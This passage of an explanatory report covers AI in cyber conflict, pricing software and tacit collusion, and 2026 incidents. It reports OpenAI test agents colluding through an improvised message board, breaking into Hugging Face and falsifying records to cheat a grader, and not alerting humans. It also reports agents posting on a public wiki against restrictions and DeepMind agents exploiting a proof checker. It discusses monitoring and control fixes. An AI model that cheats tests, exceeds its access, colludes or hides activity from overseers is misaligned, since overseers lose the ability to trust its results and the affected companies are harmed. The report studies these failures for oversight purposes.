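The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers at first and perhaps defenders later. Attackers can adopt it quickly because they need few people's agreement. Defenders could eventually use it to search for flaws, install patches and watch for intruders continuously, drawing on knowledge of their own systems that outsiders would struggle to match. Their consultation offers no formal findings or recommendations, and they warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defence.

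CNAS is more worried about the longer term. It accepts that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, mostly by letting them monitor more activity and respond faster, but it gives three reasons this could change. The first is the cost of running the strongest models. The second is that attacks may become fully automatic. Complex attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which is partly why they played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI could remove that limit. The third is that unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because they suffer when it fails, while many attackers don't mind collateral damage. CNAS regards the outcome as open and thinks governments can influence it through research and regulation.

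In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, published on the website Lawfare, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) argues that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. Large organisations also have more data for a defensive system to analyse. He therefore expects AI to help defenders most where the stakes are highest, making cyber conflict between states calmer. However, he thinks a state that finds ordinary attacks too difficult might gamble on a single dramatic one. He also expects cybercrime to get worse, because criminals can use AI to attack many small organisations that lack good defences.

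Maschmeyer uses the 2025 espionage campaign as evidence. The attackers failed against most of their targets, so a state that needed to get into one particular organisation would probably have failed. This is a reasonable point about spying on a chosen target, but it is much less reassuring about crime, because a thief may not care which organisation they get into. An attacker with a 10% chance against each of 30 organisations has a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

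He also discusses a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government without AI. The comparison suggests that AI made the later theft easier but not unusually damaging.

Maschmeyer's weakest claim is that built-in limits prevent language models from doing original work at the highest level. His article appeared the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and does not discuss it. A model that finds flaws experts had missed for decades is doing more than the simple, high-volume work he describes. His point about deception may still hold, because getting into a network and staying there unnoticed are different skills.

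CNAS argues that AI's unreliability burdens defenders, while Maschmeyer argues that it burdens skilled attackers, because a single password invented by the AI may expose their operation. Both can be right, since mistakes hurt whoever has more to lose. Hospitals and spy agencies need reliable tools, but a criminal who can move on to the next target does not. As models become more reliable, hospitals and spy agencies should therefore gain more than criminals.

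Patching matters to all three arguments. Maschmeyer explicitly makes his forecast conditional on it, and accepts that attackers may win if organisations remain slow to fix the flaws AI finds. The figures from Glasswing and the November outages suggest that this condition is not yet met. For now, the National Academies' view that attackers have the near-term advantage fits the evidence best, although more of the evidence concerns criminals and small organisations than conflict between states. Successful attacks on well-defended governments are also the least likely to become public.

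### Whether defenders go easy on their own model

No published case appears to show a defending model going easy on an attacker that runs the same model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The table shows how many targets or machines the attacker captured. In the first two networks, a single defending agent controlled every machine.

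| Simulated network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six machines | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Thirty machines | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A technology company | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| A healthcare provider and a government agency | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Claude held off its own copy at least as well as alias2-mini did. At the technology company, Claude tripled the time the attacker needed to win, from about four hours to twelve. alias2-mini noticed the intruder sooner there, after about 20 minutes compared with two hours for Claude, but then mistakenly locked itself out of its own defence. In the last network, alias2-mini relied mostly on existing protections, while Claude found and blocked the attacker itself.

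This is very weak evidence against leniency. Claude is the more capable model, so it could have gone somewhat easy on its copy and still matched or beaten alias2-mini. On the last two networks in the table, each defender faced the attacker only once. Balassone's matches can't settle the question either, because every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and there was no other pairing to compare. Neither study was designed to detect leniency, and a lenient defender could easily look like an incompetent one, since both might leave a flaw unpatched or take two hours to notice an intruder.

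Defenders may also have had little opportunity to favour their own kind. In the procurement experiment by Cassel and colleagues, Claude's generosity depended on a label that identified the other agent. A defender mostly sees network traffic and records of commands, which may not reveal which model produced them. Investigators of real attacks often can't tell either. They could in the 2025 campaign, but Anthropic does not report comparing Claude's analysis of the attack with another model's, so any leniency could have gone unnoticed.

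A defender who searches first can benefit from using the same model as the attacker. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender's model finds 60, which the defender patches. An attacker with an unrelated model that also finds 60% of flaws would find about 24 of the remaining 40. An attacker with the same model would tend to find fewer, because most of the flaws it can detect have been patched. In monitoring, by contrast, a monitor that shares the agent's blind spots misses the agent's mistakes. The security benefit is smaller in practice because a model can find different flaws each time it searches, and there is no benefit against attackers who use something else.

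The contests provide no evidence about shared rewards, since the attacker and defender of each machine always had opposed aims. As in bargaining, a proper test of leniency would pit the model against both a copy of itself and an equally capable rival, and sometimes switch the opponents' labels. It would also require many more matches than anyone has published so far. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the patching rate from 54% to 44%, researchers would need almost 400 defence attempts against each kind of attacker, compared with the 46 in Balassone's contest.

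## Pricing and trading software observed in real markets

Companies used software to set prices and trade shares long before language models could do either, so researchers can look in real markets for the effects seen in the pricing experiments. The evidence is messier than that from simulations because outsiders seldom know which firms use which software, and nobody can calculate exactly what a litre of petrol or a flat would have cost under full competition.

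### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit, and apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. Regulators introduced the rule because they worried about tacit collusion and high prices. But the rule also gives each station a live record of what its rivals charge, which it can use to catch undercutting. In 2017, software that could use such records to set prices became widely available. Its suppliers have said that most stations using it let it run without human intervention.

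Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured how the software affected competition. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the team inferred this from each station's behaviour, using a method that two members, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe in a short article of the same name. They looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. They dated the sharpest change in each, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those dates fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the suppliers' account of when they began selling the software widely.

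A well-run station might both buy new software early and earn more for unrelated reasons, so a direct comparison of adopters with other stations would be misleading. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software regardless of any one station's circumstances. Using these predictions, the team estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by about 15%.

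The software raised margins much more at stations with local rivals than at stations without them. This suggests that it weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should help both kinds of station about equally. In markets with two stations, margins rose if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted it, compared with similar markets where none did. An MSI notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30%, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

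In a 2021 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues also found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Average prices there ended up about 4 cents per litre higher, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. A better forecasting tool should raise margins sooner, whereas software that learns by trial and error could well need a year to find that undercutting is unprofitable. But the draft's data end in December 2018, roughly 18 months after most stations seem to have adopted the software, so they cover only about the first six months of higher margins.

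Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Economic theory would predict this change, because a fast response makes undercutting much less profitable. In the earlier example of two shops, a discount factor of 0.7 per month is equivalent to about 0.99 per day. If the shops could respond to each other's cuts within a day instead of a month, they could keep the high price even in the version where collusion needed a discount factor of 0.8.

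### What the petrol study leaves open

Assad and colleagues inferred adoption, so they probably misclassified some stations. A new manager, like the software, could change both how often a station reprices and how fast it reacts to rivals within a month. Random mistakes would tend to hide an effect. A more serious problem would be if brands that bought the software changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time, because the software's estimated effect would include the effects of those changes. In the draft, they also predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, as a check and got broadly similar results.

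The study's data also don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the product of one supplier, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might charge similar prices because one program advised both. If they had different suppliers, the programs would have had to learn to adapt to each other's pricing. Clark and Ershov say that these possibilities have different implications for regulators, and recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

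Other field studies cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, add some support. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that looked like tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that prices rose for all sellers when only some of them had faster pricing technology, whereas in the German result, one adopter in a pair made no difference. Software may therefore raise prices in more than one way, sometimes without both sides having it.

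### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment building owners. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent cuts or otherwise aligned competitors' prices. RealPage also allegedly hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

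Landlords might gain from sharing an adviser. Suppose a landlord has 90 tenants who each pay $2,000 a month, and could attract five more by cutting the rent to $1,950. The landlord's monthly income would rise from $180,000 to $185,250, so an adviser who considered only that income would recommend the cut. But if four of the five new tenants would come from a rival building that also charges $2,000, the rival would lose $8,000 a month. An adviser who considered both landlords' income would see a combined loss of $2,750 and recommend against the cut.

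Renters began filing class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The court found the settlements fair to the renters, but that finding does not establish that the defendants fixed rents.

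The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, from November 2025, shows more clearly what the government thinks is wrong with such software. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. It could still train its models on such data, but only if they were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. It would have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. It would also have to stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against landlords that had used the software. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

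The RealPage settlement mostly restricts what information about rival landlords the software can use, and it leaves those landlords free to use the same software. These terms should prevent RealPage from working out which landlords would lose tenants to which rivals this month. They do less to stop a program from giving every customer similar advice by applying the same method to the same public facts. In *Closing Costs*, comments submitted to the Justice Department, Fisher (2026) agrees with the settlement's goals but questions whether its terms will achieve them.

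RealPage argued that the federal deal had made a separate case by several states moot, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument. The District of Columbia also has a case, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### When rivals share a supplier

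Landlords allegedly gave private data to a single company, RealPage, which then advised them all. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. The rivals don't need to punish or even watch each other, because the hub can coordinate them. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, each agent worked for one firm and saw no private data from its rivals.

Electricity markets offer some evidence of how sharing a software supplier affects companies' bids. Companies that own large batteries often pay a software provider to decide what price to ask for their stored power. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found that bids from the same provider moved together more than bids from different providers. The gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave everyone more information about the state of the market. This could happen without any intention to coordinate,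 since a program that uses the same information to bid for ten customers will tend to produce similar bids for all ten. The effect resembles correlated error, although the matching decisions need not be mistakes.

The study then tested whether each battery's bids made sense for its owner alone. A battery can reasonably hold power back today if it expects a better price tomorrow, so the researchers estimated what the stored power would be worth later. The batteries held back more power than this could explain. One possible reason is that the provider's software also factored in gains to the provider's other customers. Costs that the researchers didn't observe, such as wear on the battery, could also explain the difference, but they would have to be large.

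The same study cites Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing took competitors' profits into account. If so, pricing systems from the same supplier can come close to sharing a reward, even when their customers are separate companies. Two landlords with identical software could still compete, but only if each copy served only its own customer's interests.

### The flash crash of May 2010

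Automated systems can also do damage without anyone gaining from it. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, about 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% of their value.

The official account, by the two US agencies that regulate share and futures trading, begins with a mutual fund that wanted to protect itself against falling prices. The fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the futures regulator, puts the contracts' value at over $4 billion. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce.

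High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later, their programs began selling heavily to reduce the traders' risk. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), this additional trading made the fund's program sell faster, because that program based its pace on trading volume.

Suppose a program tries to keep its sales at a tenth of all trading. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 1,000. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until 20,000 change hands in a minute, it sells 2,000, even though no new buyers have appeared. The extra selling pushes the price down, which gives the other programs more reason to sell.

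Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the futures fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the worst minute or so, the high-frequency traders were rapidly reselling contracts to one another. The official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, called this a "hot potato" effect. Some people in the industry were unconvinced, and Chilton wrote that there was no single culprit, but the basic sequence of events is the same however much blame the fund deserves.

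One program was selling a large holding and the others were limiting their risk, which was roughly what their owners wanted. None of them gained from the crash as a cartel gains from a high price, so the usual remedies for collusion, such as encouraging confessions or rotating the traders, would not have helped, though a limit on how fast the fund's program could sell into a falling market might have. The programs did not have to run on the same software, as long as they reacted to the same signal in the same direction, faster than people could intervene.

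### What competition law forbids

Competition law generally forbids agreements to keep prices high, not high prices themselves. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Two petrol stations break the law if they agree on a price, but usually not if each watches the other's sign and decides not to start a price war, even if drivers pay just as much. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions a firm can therefore lawfully adopt pricing software on its own initiative, even if the result is tacit collusion.

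There are practical reasons for drawing the line there. A court can't easily tell whether a high price comes from collusion or from high costs, and it can't reasonably order a petrol station to ignore the prices across the road. Emails and meetings are more definite evidence. But the line leaves a gap when two programs learn to match each other's prices, since there may be no emails or meetings to find.

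Most of the legal changes of 2025 and 2026 deal with shared software and data. In October 2025, California and New York enacted laws aimed at pricing algorithms that competitors share, though New York's covers only residential rents. An important federal ruling came in July 2026, when an appeals court revived a private lawsuit over hotels in Atlantic City that a lower court had dismissed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The appeals court held that it was enough to allege that the hotels gave current, confidential data to a common pricing platform, knowing that their competitors were doing the same, and then followed its recommendations at a very high rate.

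The decision makes it easier to sue over a common platform, though the hotel guests still have to prove what they allege. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, stressed in September that a criminal prosecution would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go, and to come forward at the first sign of trouble. He also said that engineers, salespeople and outside suppliers may each know part of how a pricing system works, so more people could report it. Leniency can therefore still encourage people to come forward, even when software sets the prices.

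None of this does much about independent programs that learn to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov discuss proposals to examine the pricing rule instead of searching for communication. A program's rule is in its code, not in someone's head as it is when people collude. An authority could prohibit certain rules, or test a program in a simulated market and object if it kept prices high by punishing every price cut. Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that stronger evidence of harm might justify making software suppliers liable as well.

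The rule would be harder to inspect in a language model, because nobody can reliably read the model's weights. A regulator could still test the model in a simulated market, but would have to use each firm's own instructions, because prices depend so much on the prompt. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms disclose those instructions and recommend testing several wordings before a firm deploys an agent. Disclosure would help only if firms also reported later changes, since they can rewrite a prompt in seconds.

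### Older software and language models

Almost all of this field evidence concerns older kinds of software. The flash crash happened in 2010, the German data end before language models could run a shop, and the first lawsuits against RealPage date from 2022. The electricity study is recent but concerns specialised bidding software for batteries. No field study of prices set by language-model agents seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Who Leads and Who Collects* and the work by Bichler and colleagues, both from October, use simulated markets.

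The older evidence suggests that software can raise prices in real markets, which makes it more plausible that language-model agents could too. But it is a poor guide to how quickly they would do so. The German software seems to have needed about a year, while language models in the experiments often reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. If stations repriced several times a day, that many rounds would take a few months at most.

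A field study of language-model agents would again face the German team's first problem, because sellers rarely announce which model sets their prices. A switch between two automated systems that reprice equally often would also be harder to detect. Regulators could instead ask suppliers and sellers directly, as Clark and Ershov recommended for petrol, and record the date of each change and the model behind it.

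## Agents meant to work apart that cooperated in 2026

The best field evidence on language-model agents comes from AI companies' own tests, because developers keep records of what each agent wrote and did. In several tests in 2026, agents cooperated in ways their developers had not intended. In the most serious case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test.

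OpenAI gave each of these agents its own task and meant to keep them apart, so that each result would reflect one agent's ability. The agents were not on opposing sides, but many forms of oversight depend on the same kind of separation. Drexler's panel of critics, for example, protects people only if the critics can't agree among themselves on what to report.

Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI gave its own account in *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000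 worth of free use of its models for their analysis. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact anything that was not already public.

### A test that became a break-in

ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment.

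The agents did share one internal service, which supplied them with software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could use the service to leave a note asking others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

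Some agents also got onto the public internet, where one found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these login details, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get deeper into the company's network. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the network.

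Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Outside forensic specialists supported its work, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The link to OpenAI became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

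The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The worst of the attack may therefore have ended by luck, before either company's defences stopped it.

### Why they helped one another

Many of the agents had a task they couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to exploit through the flaw the agent has to use. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that at least one model had solved.

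The agents also shared a mistaken belief about how they would be graded. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that an AI grader would check how they had obtained the data and reject their answers as cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the supposed grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

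Any trick that fooled the grader would have helped every agent that had been given an impossible task, and one agent's success did not lower another's score. OpenAI had separated the agents' roles, but their interests were still almost completely aligned. This made them more like students secretly sharing exam answers than rival sellers, who still compete for the same customers.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most agents joined to get help with their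 own tasks.

Agents also took up goals from one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined the attack, often dropping other projects. One agent became a kind of manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, and one gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

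Training probably contributed to the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be especially persistent and collaborative. OpenAI believes the habit of working together spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Agents had also occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, which then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

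OpenAI had trained the model to be a good teammate, and the model then encountered many other agents it could treat as teammates. This is a more ordinary explanation for the cooperation than solidarity among AI systems. Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions, since a message from another agent can look much like one from a user.

### Sacrifices and quarrels

Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could crash their own environment or ruin their own result, to learn something useful to the others. Coordinators appointed recruiters to look for volunteers among agents with little of their working budget left.

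One agent hesitated to take part because it still had a very large budget. Others urged it to go ahead, and it eventually agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed the grader would reject it anyway because of something it had already seen.

Unlike the two shops, these agents could not expect to benefit later, because an agent stops running once its task is over and nobody can return the favour. The investigators found a few cases in which agents traded help for help, but agents gave much of their help without getting anything in return. Agents that expected to fail had little to lose by helping. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would not give up even a 2% chance of passing to help strangers. Either these agents gave some weight to the others' success, as the models in the peer-preservation experiments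 seemed to, or they were inclined to do what other agents asked.

Some agents were less generous. The one that first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out when its turn came because it judged the danger to its task too great. Another considered keeping a discovery to itself until it had got what it needed, because a rush of other agents might spoil the opportunity.

The agents also got in each other's way because so many of them were using the same resources. They developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, but didn't always follow them. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave its shared files alone, later found that they had changed, and suspected that someone reckless or malicious was responsible. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name,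 some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who had sent them.

Few of these disputes were about whether to attack Hugging Face. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that proposed the plan obeyed. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

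No agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one.

Drexler would expect such a large conspiracy to be fragile. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's true chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible because the agents had nearly the same training and no obvious person to tell.

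### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Agents in training had been leaving notes for each other since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced it to agents that were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

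The agents were so active that the shared service failed on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. A new message board appeared the day after the restart.

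The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the tests, began tracing what the agents had done and informed Hugging Face on 20 July.

The two reports describe gaps in coverage and response, not a monitor siding with the agents. OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' chains of thought, but mainly for its employees' coding agents, and it was not running its current monitoring system on these tests. The incident is therefore poor evidence about collusion between monitors and agents. A monitor might have reported everything or been drawn into cooperating, as the other agents were.

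Since July, OpenAI has also monitored the training and testing of its most advanced models in this way. The monitors look for behavior such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts reach them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

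OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, a separate AI reviewer that OpenAI offers to users of its coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested the systems on an incident it already understood. The agents also wrote quite openly about what they were doing, which would have made them easier to monitor. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might write less of it down.

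The new rule about pausing may matter more than better detection, because in June staff had already learned that agents were using an improvised message board and let the test continue. An earlier alert would have changed little if they had responded the same way.

OpenAI also used AI to review millions of past training and test runs. The review showed that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software managed to copy the original and got full marks. Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI could have found this in its records before July, but had not yet searched them this way.

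### Investigators who had to trust the same model

The outside investigators faced a similar problem of scale. Most transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 would take a person more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and select passages for the investigators to check. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

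These AI investigators made mistakes that the humans sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A later search found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and the investigators expect it missed some. Every example they found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

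The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI investigator's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI investigator reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents had approved it.

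The model judging these agents described their misconduct too kindly, which looks like leniency toward agents that ran on the same model or a closely related one. But it may instead adopt the viewpoint of anyone whose reasoning it reads at length, including a person or a rival's model. As with the Claude Code monitor, giving the same transcripts to another developer's model would help distinguish these explanations.

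Wijk and colleagues also considered the worse possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied during the investigation to protect other agents, since it had cooperated with them in activity it knew to be forbidden. The investigators saw no sign of this, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Their doubts matter most for the findings about motives and deception, which depend heavily on the model's judgment. The basic scale of the cooperation is more certain. The investigators' AI agents identified the likely sender of 99 out of 100 randomly sampled messages.

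The investigators thought they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. They caught several of its errors by checking its work by hand, and they believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. For now, AI investigators seem most useful for finding passages that a person should read, and least reliable when summarizing what another AI system was trying to do.

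### Thousands of posts on a public wiki

In September, outside researchers revealed that other OpenAI agents had cooperated in a similar way in June, before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) recounts that they found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents' task required them to look things up online, but they were supposed to be able only to read websites, not write on them.

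The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. An agent that arrived late could sometimes copy an answer another had already found. When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages, one of them set up a backup, according to TechSpot. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company intervened.

At first, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm whose agents these were. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then acknowledged the incident and called it a case of misalignment. OpenAI argued that the AI industry has no standard for when to disclose such behaviour, which may be true, but the wiki's owner and the public learned the full story from volunteers. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers soon found more sites where agents had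 gathered, so there may be other cases that nobody has found yet.

The wiki is a useful comparison because each agent ran for only about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the agents had little chance to build trust or repay favours. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Albore and Garcia (2026) used the public record to study what each new agent could see before it wrote anything. As their title suggests, they attribute the agents' collective behaviour to copying.

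Copying also helps to explain events on OpenAI's internal message board. One agent created a personal mailbox for replies. Hours later, another agent inspected a similar mailbox and copied the idea to make its own. If new agents mostly do what they see others doing, a few early posts can shape what hundreds of agents do, even if none of them planned to cooperate at the start. A developer might therefore prevent much of this cooperation by finding and removing the first posts quickly.

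### Mathematics agents that complained

Google DeepMind saw agents respond differently to cheating. It had 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model try to prove 71 mathematical statements. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had permission to cooperate, using a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Google DeepMind told them not to cheat and warned that they would get no credit for it.

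After the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. The program added each accepted proof to the library, so other agents could see the trick and copy it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, according to both Clark and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

Nine of the 100 agents used the trick readily. Another five refused at first but later gave in, partly because the cheats went unpunished. Each problem also closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents kept losing problems to cheats. Sixty-two agents never noticed the cheating. The other 24 refused to cheat and took some action against it, so nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the cheating objected.

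Several agents reported the others through a private channel meant for telling the organisers about bugs or grievances. They described the weakness and demanded that the cheating agents be disqualified. One stopped working in protest, and another posted a public warning that the results were a sham. The agents could not remove a false proof themselves, and nobody was watching the channel, so DeepMind's researchers read the complaints only after the run had ended.

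By contrast, none of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a person, though the attack was much more serious than false proofs. This is probably partly because DeepMind's agents had an obvious way to complain, while some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had nobody to tell. DeepMind's honest agents also had more reason to complain, because each fraudulent proof took away a problem they could have solved. An OpenAI agent that reported the others would have lost their help and gained nothing.

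A complaints channel is easy to provide, and DeepMind's result suggests that some agents will use one without being told to. But someone has to read the complaints in time. DeepMind's agents finished cheating in less than half an hour, so a daily check would have been too late. A developer could have an AI monitor read the complaints first and alert a person if they seemed serious, although the monitor might overlook the same things the agents do.

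### What the agents had in common

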